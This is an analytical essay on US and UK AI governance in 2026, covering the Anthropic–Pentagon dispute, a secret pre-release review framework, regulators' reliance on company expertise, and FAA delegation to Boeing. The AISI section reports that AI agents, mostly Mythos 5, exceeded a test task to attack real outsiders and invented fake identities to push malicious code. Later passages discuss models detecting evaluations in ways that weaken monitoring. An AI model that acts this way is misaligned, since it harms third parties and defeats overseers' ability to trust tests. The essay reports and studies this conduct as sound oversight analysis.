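Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November the request was still pending and neither side had announced a settlement. Morse predicted that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction had been on hold in another court until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

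For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of what its contractors supply to it. The wider measures are blocked, including the government-wide ban and the order that military contractors stop all dealings with Anthropic. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers had already retreated from that order in court, saying contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department.

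### Three readings of the dispute

The simplest reading is that there was no fusion, because Anthropic resisted. This fits the definition well, since Anthropic risked losing billions by refusing to help with what it saw as an abuse of power. The department was equally willing to act against a supplier whose product it admired. On this evidence, a $200 million contract and a year of daily use did not make either side afraid of the other.

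But the department wanted more freedom to use the model and objected that Anthropic's limits were too strict; it was not enforcing a safety rule. The dispute therefore provides little evidence on whether the department would accept losing a useful model that a regulator had found unsafe. The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models come closer to testing this, although the government was acting against a company with which it had already fallen out.

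Anthropic's resistance was also limited. It gave up most of its restrictions, accepted offensive cyber operations, kept negotiating after the designation and offered the government free help with Mythos. Anthropic could afford to refuse, but a smaller developer that earned half its revenue from the department might not have refused in February.

Someone who believes in fusion could reply that the state punished Anthropic's resistance, and that such punishment is how it brings companies into line. Hegseth went far beyond ending a contract and tried to cut Anthropic off from every firm that sells to the military. Lin concluded that the aim was to make a public example of the company. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.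 Bot Mutiny reports Henderson's warning that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

This reading explains why a rival might keep quiet even if the department's money means little to it. It explains fusion less well, because fusion requires each side to depend on the other. A government that can force a supplier to obey, and can do without it, has subordinated the company, which is closer to nationalisation than to partnership. That is worrying for citizens, but it does not show that the state would spare the company. If anything, the government's readiness to punish a developer shows that it can be hard on one when it wants to.

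Despite the punishment, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief for Anthropic, and so did several technology trade associations and 149 former judges. Judge Lin stopped most of the measures within a month. Courts outside the government's control therefore still constrained it, but the D.C. Circuit's deference on national security shows how much narrower that constraint can become when a dispute concerns the military. That deference gives some support to the objection's fourth premise, that outsiders have less control over the joined power of state and companies.

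The remaining interpretation is that rivals filled the gap, so the state depended on no single company. Hegseth made this point at the February meeting, and OpenAI's announcement the same week supported it. GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by July, according to Nextgov. In the earlier example's terms, *s*, the share of the loss that remains after switching suppliers, was low enough for the department to act. Competition among developers can protect the state from dependence, as the market liberals would expect.

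The speed of the switch varied, though. Agencies that used Claude for office work could drop it in a weekend, while the Defense Department gave itself 180 days to remove it. Hegseth's threat to compel supply suggests that he did not regard the other vendors as full substitutes. The government also remained interested in Mythos when relations were at their worst. A state may have five suppliers for most purposes but only one for the capability it wants most at a given time, and the next release can change which supplier that is.

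Competition between developers makes the state less dependent on any one company, but it also weakens each company's ability to refuse. Anthropic could not stop the department from getting a model for the uses Anthropic objected to, as long as another developer was willing to supply one. Its refusal mattered mainly because it made the issue public.

Having several suppliers also helps only when the state acts against one of them at a time. Suppose a regulator finds the same dangerous flaw in the models of Google, OpenAI and xAI, and wants all three withdrawn until the companies fix it. The department would then have no other supplier to switch to, so *s* would be close to one and the department would have a strong reason to ask the regulator to wait.

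## Early access to models and the state as tester and user

Regulation requires someone in government to examine new models, though it does not require an army to buy AI. Under a model-access agreement, a developer lets a government body test or use a model, often before release. The objection's first premise is about this kind of access. Such access would be fairly harmless if the government only ran tests, but the agencies best able to test a model's hacking skills are also the ones most likely to want to use them.

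### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements did not cover other frontier developers and included no provision for telling the public about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

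Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. The agreements let CAISI evaluate their models before release, assess them afterwards and do related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The government also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Commerce secretary's instructions and President Trump's AI plan. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, reports that CAISI has done 40 pre-release evaluations and that it deleted the details of the new agreements from its website within days.

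Under such an agreement, the developer gives the government access to a product it has not yet sold and accepts some risk of a leak. The government learns what the model can do without relying on the developer's word. In return, the developer gets testers who may know about threats it does not, and perhaps some goodwill. But a developer that dislikes the results can stop cooperating.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

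President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Mythos had alarmed officials. Section 3, as published in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created a second route to the models and put security agencies in charge of it:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how good a model is at hacking. They share the assessments with developers "as appropriate".
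2. The NSA director sets the score at which a model becomes a covered frontier model, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other defence officials.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The access comes with terms on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use.
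5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, which are organisations that receive the model early, mainly so that they can protect critical infrastructure such as power grids or banks.

A final clause rules out reading the section as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but hacks poorly would not qualify. CAISI's parent agency helps design the benchmark but is not among those the NSA director must consult about the threshold. The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. The word "other" suggests that the government is a trusted partner too, which fits poorly with its role as an inspector.

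The clause on licences is also narrower than it seems, because it limits only section 3 and not the government's other powers. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with the export-control directive described earlier, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. Access to Mythos 5 was restored at first only to trusted partners that government agencies had designated. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. This account comes from *Complaint* (2026), filed by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government. A few days before the controls ended, OpenAI had limited its own new models to vetted partners at the government's request, without any public order.

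### What changed between May and June

Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May in front of AI executives, but called it off hours beforehand. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the unsigned draft in full. The draft's only important difference from the signed order is that it would have given the government up to 90 days of access instead of 30. It was already voluntary and already contained the clause on licences.

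A source told Axios that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI czar in March, secured both the shorter window and the voluntary terms (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). Sacks may well have got the window shortened after 21 May, but if he also won the voluntary terms, he must have done so earlier.

Accounts of the cancelled signing conflict. Sacks, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and xAI's Elon Musk spoke to Trump between the night before and that morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that Musk said Trump had called him only after declining to sign, and that Meta gave a similar account of Zuckerberg's conversation. Politico's explanation was that too few top executives could get to Washington in time. Trump said he did not want anything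 to get in the way of America's lead over China.

The companies wanted different things from the May order. OpenAI supported it, according to the news site Semafor, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also favoured voluntary vetting. But some companies reportedly lobbied to cut the window from 90 days to 14. The final window was 30 days, so the companies that objected got most of the cut they wanted.

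Carpenter and Moss would judge whether this is regulatory capture by asking what the public interest required, but nobody has published how long a proper test takes. The Congressional Research Service says the review might be too short to find the risks, but does not say that 30 days is too short. The evidence that companies influenced the order is therefore stronger than the evidence that their influence harmed the public. The evidence of fusion is weaker still, since none of these accounts suggests that the government gave way because it depended on Meta or xAI.

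### The framework of August 2026

The order gave officials 60 days to write the voluntary framework, and they finished on time. On 4 August they briefed a handful of companies at the White House, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies at the briefing agreed to the arrangement.

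Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings and spoke to reporters. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest account:

- The framework covers closed models, meaning those that outsiders can't download, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition.
- During the 30-day review, employees have limited access to the model, which stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it.
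- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.
- The government wants models that are nearly ready for release, not early versions.

The limit on employees could be the strictest of these terms. Nolan thinks it would restrict the company's own staff's use of the model while the government examines it. Developers often use their unreleased models internally, and the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July included an unreleased model. If Nolan is right, a developer that joins the framework gives up some of this internal use for up to a month, which is a real concession to safety.

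The exclusion of open models is harder to defend on security grounds. It leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, though a voluntary American scheme could hardly have covered them anyway. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reported that officials told the companies the scheme might later include open models.

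The White House has not publicly explained why it keeps the framework private. The order classifies only the benchmark. On 3 August an official told reporters that the framework was unclassified but that the government was not going to "broadcast" such documents "to everyone". Yet the next day, according to Semafor, officials told the companies that they would hold a public event to promote the framework.

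Secrecy also affects competition between developers. Companies that missed the briefing may not volunteer their models, because they don't know what they would be agreeing to. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House in September to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs. Some smaller labs fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. Others could benefit from being left out by facing fewer obstacles while they catch up. If the loss of customers outweighs this benefit, the government will end up with fewer suppliers to switch between.

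### The records lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act to request records from four agencies on the framework's text, participants and legal basis. Only the Office of the National Cyber Director addressed the substance of the request, saying it would need more than 20 days. The group sued on 1 September and asked for an injunction to speed up the agencies' response (Protect Democracy, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, 2026).

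Two weeks later the White House science office released 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from them except that the president's science adviser and the government's chief technology officer took part in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories of records: the framework's text, the documents identifying trusted partners, the legal authority, and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. GOLD EAGLE, also created under the order, is a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies coordinate fixes for software flaws.

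On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, but it had to provide an index describing them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index.

| Record | Date (2026) | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | 31 July | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, privilege |
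| Draft executive order, with discussion of legal authority | 24 May | 7 | Privilege |
| 28 messages to AI labs naming cleared trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

The index is more informative than the 132 pages. The government began clearing trusted partners on 25 June, five weeks before the framework existed. It took the partners' names from confidential customer lists, which presumably came from the labs. So the joint choice of partners seems to mean in practice that a lab names the customers it would like to serve, and the government tells it which of them may have the model early. The only record the government found on its legal authority is a draft written before Trump signed the order.

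The national security exemption applies only to information that the government has properly classified. The official said in August that the framework was unclassified, which is hard to reconcile with using the exemption unless the government classified it later or the official was speaking imprecisely. A judge could settle the matter by reading the seven pages in private. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by 6 November.

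The framework may also limit allied governments' access to models. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. UK AISI would have no remedy if an American agreement ruled out its access.

### Tester or customer

A high score on a hacking test is a reason not to release a model to the public, but it also suggests the model would be useful for breaking into foreign computers. The NSA both defends government systems and spies abroad, so it has reason to see such a score as a danger and as an advantage. Its reported deployment of Mythos suggests that it wants such models for itself.

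The state tests these models, uses them and helps decide who else can use them. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. Section 2 of the order directs CISA to help other agencies, states and operators such as rural hospitals get covered models where appropriate.

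Görgen argues that a model which goes to the NSA before it goes on sale has become part of one country's intelligence apparatus rather than passed a safety review. Görgen was writing in May about the draft, and the point is somewhat weaker now that the leaks suggest reviewers come from several agencies. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, has said it would be "insane" for the intelligence agencies not to have early access. Both may be right, since Himes gives a good reason for the state to see the models early but no reason to treat what it does with them as a safety review.

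It is less obvious that the NSA's interest as a customer would make it lenient, because a customer can want the same things as a cautious tester. An agency that wants early access to many models would set the threshold low, so that more of them would come up for review. It might also want to keep a powerful model from the public so that hackers abroad wouldn't have it.

The two roles are more likely to conflict after the test. If the NSA uses an early model to find a flaw in software that millions of people run, it should report the flaw as a defender so it can be fixed, but as a spy agency it may prefer to keep the flaw for its own use. The roles might also conflict if a regulator wants a model withdrawn and asks the NSA how dangerous it is. If the NSA relies on the model, it would bear much of the loss from a withdrawal, so the weight *w* it gives this loss would be close to one.

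The order calls for the framework to include terms on how the government may use the models during early access, but those terms remain secret. If they allow only testing, the NSA is mainly a tester for those 30 days and becomes a customer later, under a separate contract; if they also allow intelligence work, it is a customer from the first day. Publishing this part of the framework would do much to settle which role the NSA has during early access, without revealing anything about the benchmark.

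Even as a tester, the NSA is only a partial check. It can find out what a model does, but its motives are mixed, and the order gives it no power to stop a release. The June directive shows that the state can still act against a model it wants, although the restrictions lasted only 18 days. But the Commerce Department issued that directive, which suggests that it helps to put enforcement in a different department from the main user.

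### Secrecy and voluntary participation

Critics with different politics object to the framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute calls it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors a bill for civilian-led oversight called the FRONTIER Act, says AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, argues that a rulebook can't protect the public if only the technology companies have read it.

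One reply is that secrecy protects dangerous knowledge. This is convincing for the benchmark, because a published test would show attackers which skills the government considers most dangerous, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. There is also some reason to hide the partners' names, since a list of organisations that hold the best hacking models would help anyone who wanted to steal one.

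But Protect Democracy wants the government to disclose the procedure, the participants and the criteria for choosing partners, not the benchmark or the threshold. The government could publish the criteria without naming anyone. The case for hiding the procedure is even weaker, because officials have already explained it to a group of competing companies, some of which soon talked to reporters or to people who did.

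The other reply is that joining is voluntary, so nobody needs a licence. The order supports this, two of the leading labs favoured voluntary vetting, and there is no public report of the government punishing a company for staying out. But *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that a source told Axios companies join to be in the government's "good graces". A developer deciding whether to join will also remember that Anthropic got ninety minutes' notice in June.

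Thierer's phrase fits some parts of the arrangement better than others. Nothing in the leaks suggests that the government can stop a public release after the 30 days, so to that extent the framework is not a licence. But the 28 messages look like permits for particular customers. A lab that wants to supply a covered model to a bank early apparently waits for the government to clear the bank, under criteria the bank can't read.

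Defenders of the framework also face a dilemma. If a developer can refuse, the framework does not restrain the developer that most needs restraint. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline. If a developer can't safely refuse, the government has a licensing system without published rules. A company or customer that the government treats unfairly could not sue under the order, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

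Secrecy supports the objection's fourth premise, about weaker outside control, more than the defence contracts did. Protect Democracy argues that Congress can't properly oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that courts can't review actions they can't identify. The companies that know the terms have little reason to publish them if those terms are favourable. Outsiders have learned a fair amount through leaks and the lawsuit, but slowly, and new models went through the review in the meantime.

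This secrecy is hard to blame on regulation, since the administration built the framework without a new statute and insisted that it was not regulating anyone. Görgen contrasts the framework with the Food and Drug Administration, which was created by Congress, must consult the public on its rules, and can be taken to court by companies over its decisions.

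## Government reliance on company expertise

The August 2026 framework gives officials up to 30 days with a new model, but that time is of little use unless they know what to look for. Companies hold much of the relevant knowledge, and they "are not disinterested", as Dickinson points out.

The objection's first premise concerns both access and expertise. A government can compel access. Expertise is harder to compel, though some parts of it are easier than others.

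### Four things a regulator may need

A regulator may have to get access to the model, methods of testing, the knowledge to interpret results, and trained staff from the companies.

| Need | What a law can compel | What a law can't compel | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Use of the model before release, including versions without safeguards | Access to a model whose developer stays out of the country | Testing after public release |
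| Methods of testing | Disclosure of the company's own tests and results | A good test for a danger nobody can yet measure | Government laboratories, universities |
| Knowledge to interpret results | Records, documents and answers to questions | Good judgement, or a warning about something nobody asked about | Rival developers, outside researchers |
| Trained staff | Public money for posts | People willing to take them | Training, better pay |

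Access is mainly a legal problem. The EU AI Office can demand it, while CAISI and UK AISI have to ask.

Governments can develop many of the methods themselves. UK AISI built tests of how a model might behave if a lab used it for safety research, and used them to measure whether pre-release versions of two Claude models would sabotage that research. In June 2026 AISI publicly released parts of its evaluation software. The companies also draw on the state's expertise, using AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards, according to the British government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. AISI's expertise makes it less dependent on the labs for methods, but also gives the labs a reason to value the relationship, as the objection's second premise would predict.

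A developer knows more about its model than a regulator does, because it trained the model and has seen it behave in millions of situations. A regulator can order the company to hand over its records, but it has to know which ones to ask for. The company may also have avoided learning inconvenient facts. In *Commons Ignorance* (2004), the law professor Wendy Wagner argued that US environmental law did not require companies to assess the harm they might cause, and penalised those that did by regulating them further. An AI law that placed heavier duties on any developer that found a dangerous ability would similarly reward developers for not looking thoroughly.

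Even if a legislature funds a hundred staff posts, a hundred good researchers may not apply. Hiring from the labs is an obvious solution, but it has its own risks.

### Information capture

A regulator can also have too much information. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, used the term "information capture" for gaining control over a regulation through excessive information and the cost of dealing with it. It works roughly like this:

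1. A US agency proposes a rule, and the law requires it to consider everything that anyone submits.
2. Nothing limits how much people may submit, so those with a lot at stake send in every detail and argument they have.
3. The record grows until reading it takes more time, money and expertise than most public interest groups can afford, and they drop out.
4. Nobody is left to challenge the remaining side's material, and overworked officials rely on it.

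A company can overcome its opponents by exhausting them rather than persuading them. Wagner argues that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist, and even when no company is trying to manipulate them. In this respect, the process resembles fusion more than regulatory capture.

Wagner's main examples were pollution rules. When the US Environmental Protection Agency set toxic air emission standards for more than 100 industries, companies averaged 84 informal contacts with the agency per rule before it published a proposal, compared with 0.7 for public interest groups.

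Frontier AI has the features that make this likely: the subject is technical, and the companies have far more money than their critics. But Wagner's theory is about writing rules, and neither CAISI nor UK AISI writes binding ones. A testing body more often has the opposite problem of too little information, because it sees only what a company chooses to share. The two problems can occur together if a developer publishes a long account of its tests but leaves out the most important result.

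### Who brings evidence to regulators

For an earlier study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence AI policy in the United States. Fifteen named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials consider, and thirteen named advocacy. Nine named information management, the channel closest to Wagner's. These figures reflect what a small group of experts worried about and don't measure how often companies succeeded.

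In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied the comments that companies and others submitted on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information from ten US federal agencies. They removed duplicates and comments shorter than two pages, which left 2,664 of the original 13,698. They then used AI models to find the sources each comment cited and compared comments of equal length.

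Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except private individuals. Universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often. Businesses were not unusually likely to cite their own work. Of the 38 organisations that accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations, only ten were businesses. But when businesses cited their own research, almost two-thirds of it had not yet been peer reviewed.

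Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone produce information capture. They call businesses "issue advocates", who narrow the choices before officials, and civil society groups "honest brokers", who widen them. The second label seems generous, because a campaign group can cite fifty articles in favour of a single policy, and the data don't record which policies the comments supported.

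The study is also a weak test of Wagner's theory. Wagner's concern is sheer volume, but comparing comments of equal length removes most differences in volume. Tran and colleagues also excluded the reports and articles attached to comments, where excessive volume would be easiest to see. The air pollution rules suggest that much of the contact happens before an agency publishes anything for comment. Tran and colleagues note that industry also has large advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony.

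The findings count against a simple version of the objection, in which companies win because they supply all the evidence. Other people supply more of it when a process is open and conducted in writing, but the voluntary framework for frontier models has no such process.

### Staff and budgets

The difference in resources is easier to measure. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the US institute had $10 million and about a dozen staff, while the British one had dozens of researchers and about £100 million to last until 2030. The US institute, since renamed CAISI, still had an annual budget of $10 million in 2026. In February, Anthropic reported revenue running at $14 billion a year, or $10 million in a little over six hours.

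The gap also limits what CAISI can pay. If a lab pays an experienced researcher $500,000 a year, CAISI could match that for only twenty people, even if it spent its entire budget on salaries.

A regulator can examine a model with far fewer people than a lab needs to build one. UK AISI, which describes itself as the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research, studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. Britain is therefore a fairly good test of what a state can do when it has its own experts but still needs the companies' permission.

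### What UK AISI found in July 2026

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a test of hacking ability. AI agents were attacking real people and organisations on the internet. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published an account on 4 August (AISI's *Incident Report*).

The test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model must retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, as an attacker would have, and turned off some of the developers' safeguards. It ran the exercise 122 times with several models. In ten runs, an agent went beyond the task and acted against outsiders. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test*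 (2026). In one run, Mythos 5 invented several online identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI admitted that its own test design had partly enabled the behaviour. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests in real time, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It was able to resume most of its work by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A state that tests dangerous models can evidently create some danger itself, which is one argument for giving the job to people with the relevant expertise.

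Two investigations followed, both published on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirmed that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. AISI's own investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), recreated the exercise in simulation and found that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results.

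The objection says that governments can't manage this kind of independent interpretation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to believe it is in a simulation. A developer would find it convenient to argue the reverse, but Anthropic didn't, and itself called the fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI and Anthropic did disagree over whether newer models behaved better in the same circumstances because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). This disagreement shows that AISI wasn't merely repeating what the company told it.

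### A model that suspects it is in a test

AISI's experts face a problem that access alone can't solve. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in AISI's technical report of 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), by the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技).

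Good behaviour in such a test may mean that the model is safe, or that it behaved well because it detected signs of being watched. The 96 percent figure isn't enough to tell which, since a model can detect a test and still behave as it would have anyway.

Anthropic has information that might help regulators. It used tools that read a model's internal activity to score how often Mythos 5.2 treated a situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports a result of 43 percent of the transcripts in Anthropic's automated audit, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. The two percentages come from different tests and measure different things, so the gap doesn't mean either is wrong. An outsider who can only send the model questions and read its answers could not have produced the second figure. A law could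 require the deeper access, but the regulator would still need people able to use it.

According to cheema, however, Anthropic's published account gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. If Anthropic knows and has not said, a regulator with legal powers could demand the answer. If nobody knows, the regulator lacks the knowledge for the same reason the company does. The objection tends to assume that the companies understand their models and the state doesn't. When neither does, as is sometimes the case, a government laboratory may be as likely as the developer to find the answer.

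### Expertise without legal access

AISI's record over these months supports the objection less than one might expect. It published damaging findings about models from two companies whose cooperation it needs, and an embarrassing account of its own test. The December findings are better evidence of independence, because AISI could have kept quiet about how hard the newer models were to monitor, while the July incident affected outsiders and might have come out anyway.

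Publishing is still only a minimal check. Nobody outside AISI knows what it has decided not to publish, and it has no power to act on what it finds. In October, AISI set out the safety practices it wanted developers to adopt and added that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" (AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026)). It could hardly have mandated any, so the statement is little evidence of whether it would be willing to.

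AISI also lost access to a model soon after the incident. In early September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), which recounts a Financial Times story. Anthropic had limited the model to American organisations and was coordinating with the US government on widening access, which is a more ordinary explanation than punishment for the August report. OpenAI, whose model had also appeared in that report, let AISI test its new Astra model at about the same time, and AISI received a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 later in the autumn.

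Whatever the reason, Britain's experts could do nothing about the loss of access, because their skill gave them no right to see the models. The loss may have depended as much on Washington as on Anthropic. An expert body without a right of access can be honest about every model it sees and still be a poor check, because it doesn't choose which models it sees. A legal right of access would remove this weakness without bringing AISI any closer to the companies, and might even make the relationship more distant.

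The opposite combination, full legal access and no experts, would be worse in some ways, because a regulator could collect everything a developer has but would then have to ask the developer what it means. AISI also asks developers for their views. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report for the institute by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews, some of them at frontier developers. But the team also interviewed people in government, universities and nonprofits, and had its own analysis to compare the answers with.

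### Using a company's model to examine the company

AI tools could let a small regulator do the work of a much larger one. After its models broke into outside systems in separate incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)). At one minute each, the flagged transcripts would take one person roughly 85 working years to read. A dozen officials with a good model might be able to complete a review that they could not do by hand.

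The same search shows why they should be careful. Anthropic's earlier, smaller scan had also relied on AI, and it missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. Preparing records for METR, an independent evaluator, led the company to find those transcripts, which contained a fourth incident.

A regulator that uses Claude to examine Anthropic has further problems:

- The model might go easy on its maker or on similar models. Anthropic looked for this when Claude models judged Mythos Preview and found no sign of it, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a set of notes on the company's published tests. But that was the company's own check.
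- The company might see what the regulator is asking, unless the regulator runs the model on its own machines.
- The company could withdraw the tool or change it. The regulator would then be in the position of the army in the earlier example, with its own work at stake whenever it considered a sanction.
- The company may keep a better model for itself. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described one for internal use only that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, according to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

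Using a rival's model deals with the withdrawal problem and removes the obvious conflict of interest. It helps less with shared weaknesses, because two models that make the same mistake will agree. AISI found one such weakness, in that models from several developers gave bad justifications for their actions.

Checking a sample by hand is slower but more convincing. Tran and colleagues did this after using Claude Opus 5 to classify some of the sources in their study of public comments. They kept only the classifications the model marked as high-confidence and coded the rest themselves, then checked 623 of those they had kept and found 620 correct. A regulator could do the same with a developer's transcripts if it still employed people who could recognise a wrong answer. AI tools reduce the number of experts a regulator needs, but a regulator that used them to replace its last experts would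 have to trust the company's model without being able to check its answers.

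## Oversight handed back to the companies

A regulator that lacks experts can also ask a company's own engineers to check its product. Delegated oversight is inspection or certification that the state leaves to the regulated company or to someone the company pays. It costs taxpayers little, and the people who do it usually know the product better than an official could. But their income comes from a company that wants the product approved.

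American aviation has delegated oversight this way for more than fifty years. Investigators examined the arrangement in unusual detail after two crashes, so it is a better guide to delegation than anything in AI so far. In September 2026 the leading AI companies promised President Trump an arrangement that looks similar.

### How the FAA delegates to manufacturers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify every new American aircraft design before it can enter service. It has too few engineers to check each part itself, so the law lets it delegate some of the work. House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains the procedure:

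1. The FAA decides which certification tasks to keep. It should keep new or safety-critical designs and delegate familiar, low-risk ones.
2. Authorised representatives, who are employees of the manufacturer, check the delegated parts against the FAA's standards and approve them on its behalf.
3. The FAA reviews their work, concentrating on the greatest risks.
4. If the design meets the minimum standards, the FAA issues a type certificate.

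In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

The FAA used to appoint such representatives individually, and each of them dealt directly with an FAA official. In 2005 it created a programme that let experienced manufacturers choose them instead. At Boeing, communication between the representatives and the FAA's experts then went through managers, which spared the agency many enquiries but also kept some concerns from reaching it. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that, under the old system, engineers knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would.

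### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor at a time. False sensor readings set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people on board.

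In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had between 42 and 45 employees, including about two dozen engineers, to supervise about 1,500 authorised representatives. If the engineers had divided the representatives evenly and spent half an hour a week on each, supervision would have taken each engineer about thirty hours a week. The engineers also had their own certification work to do.

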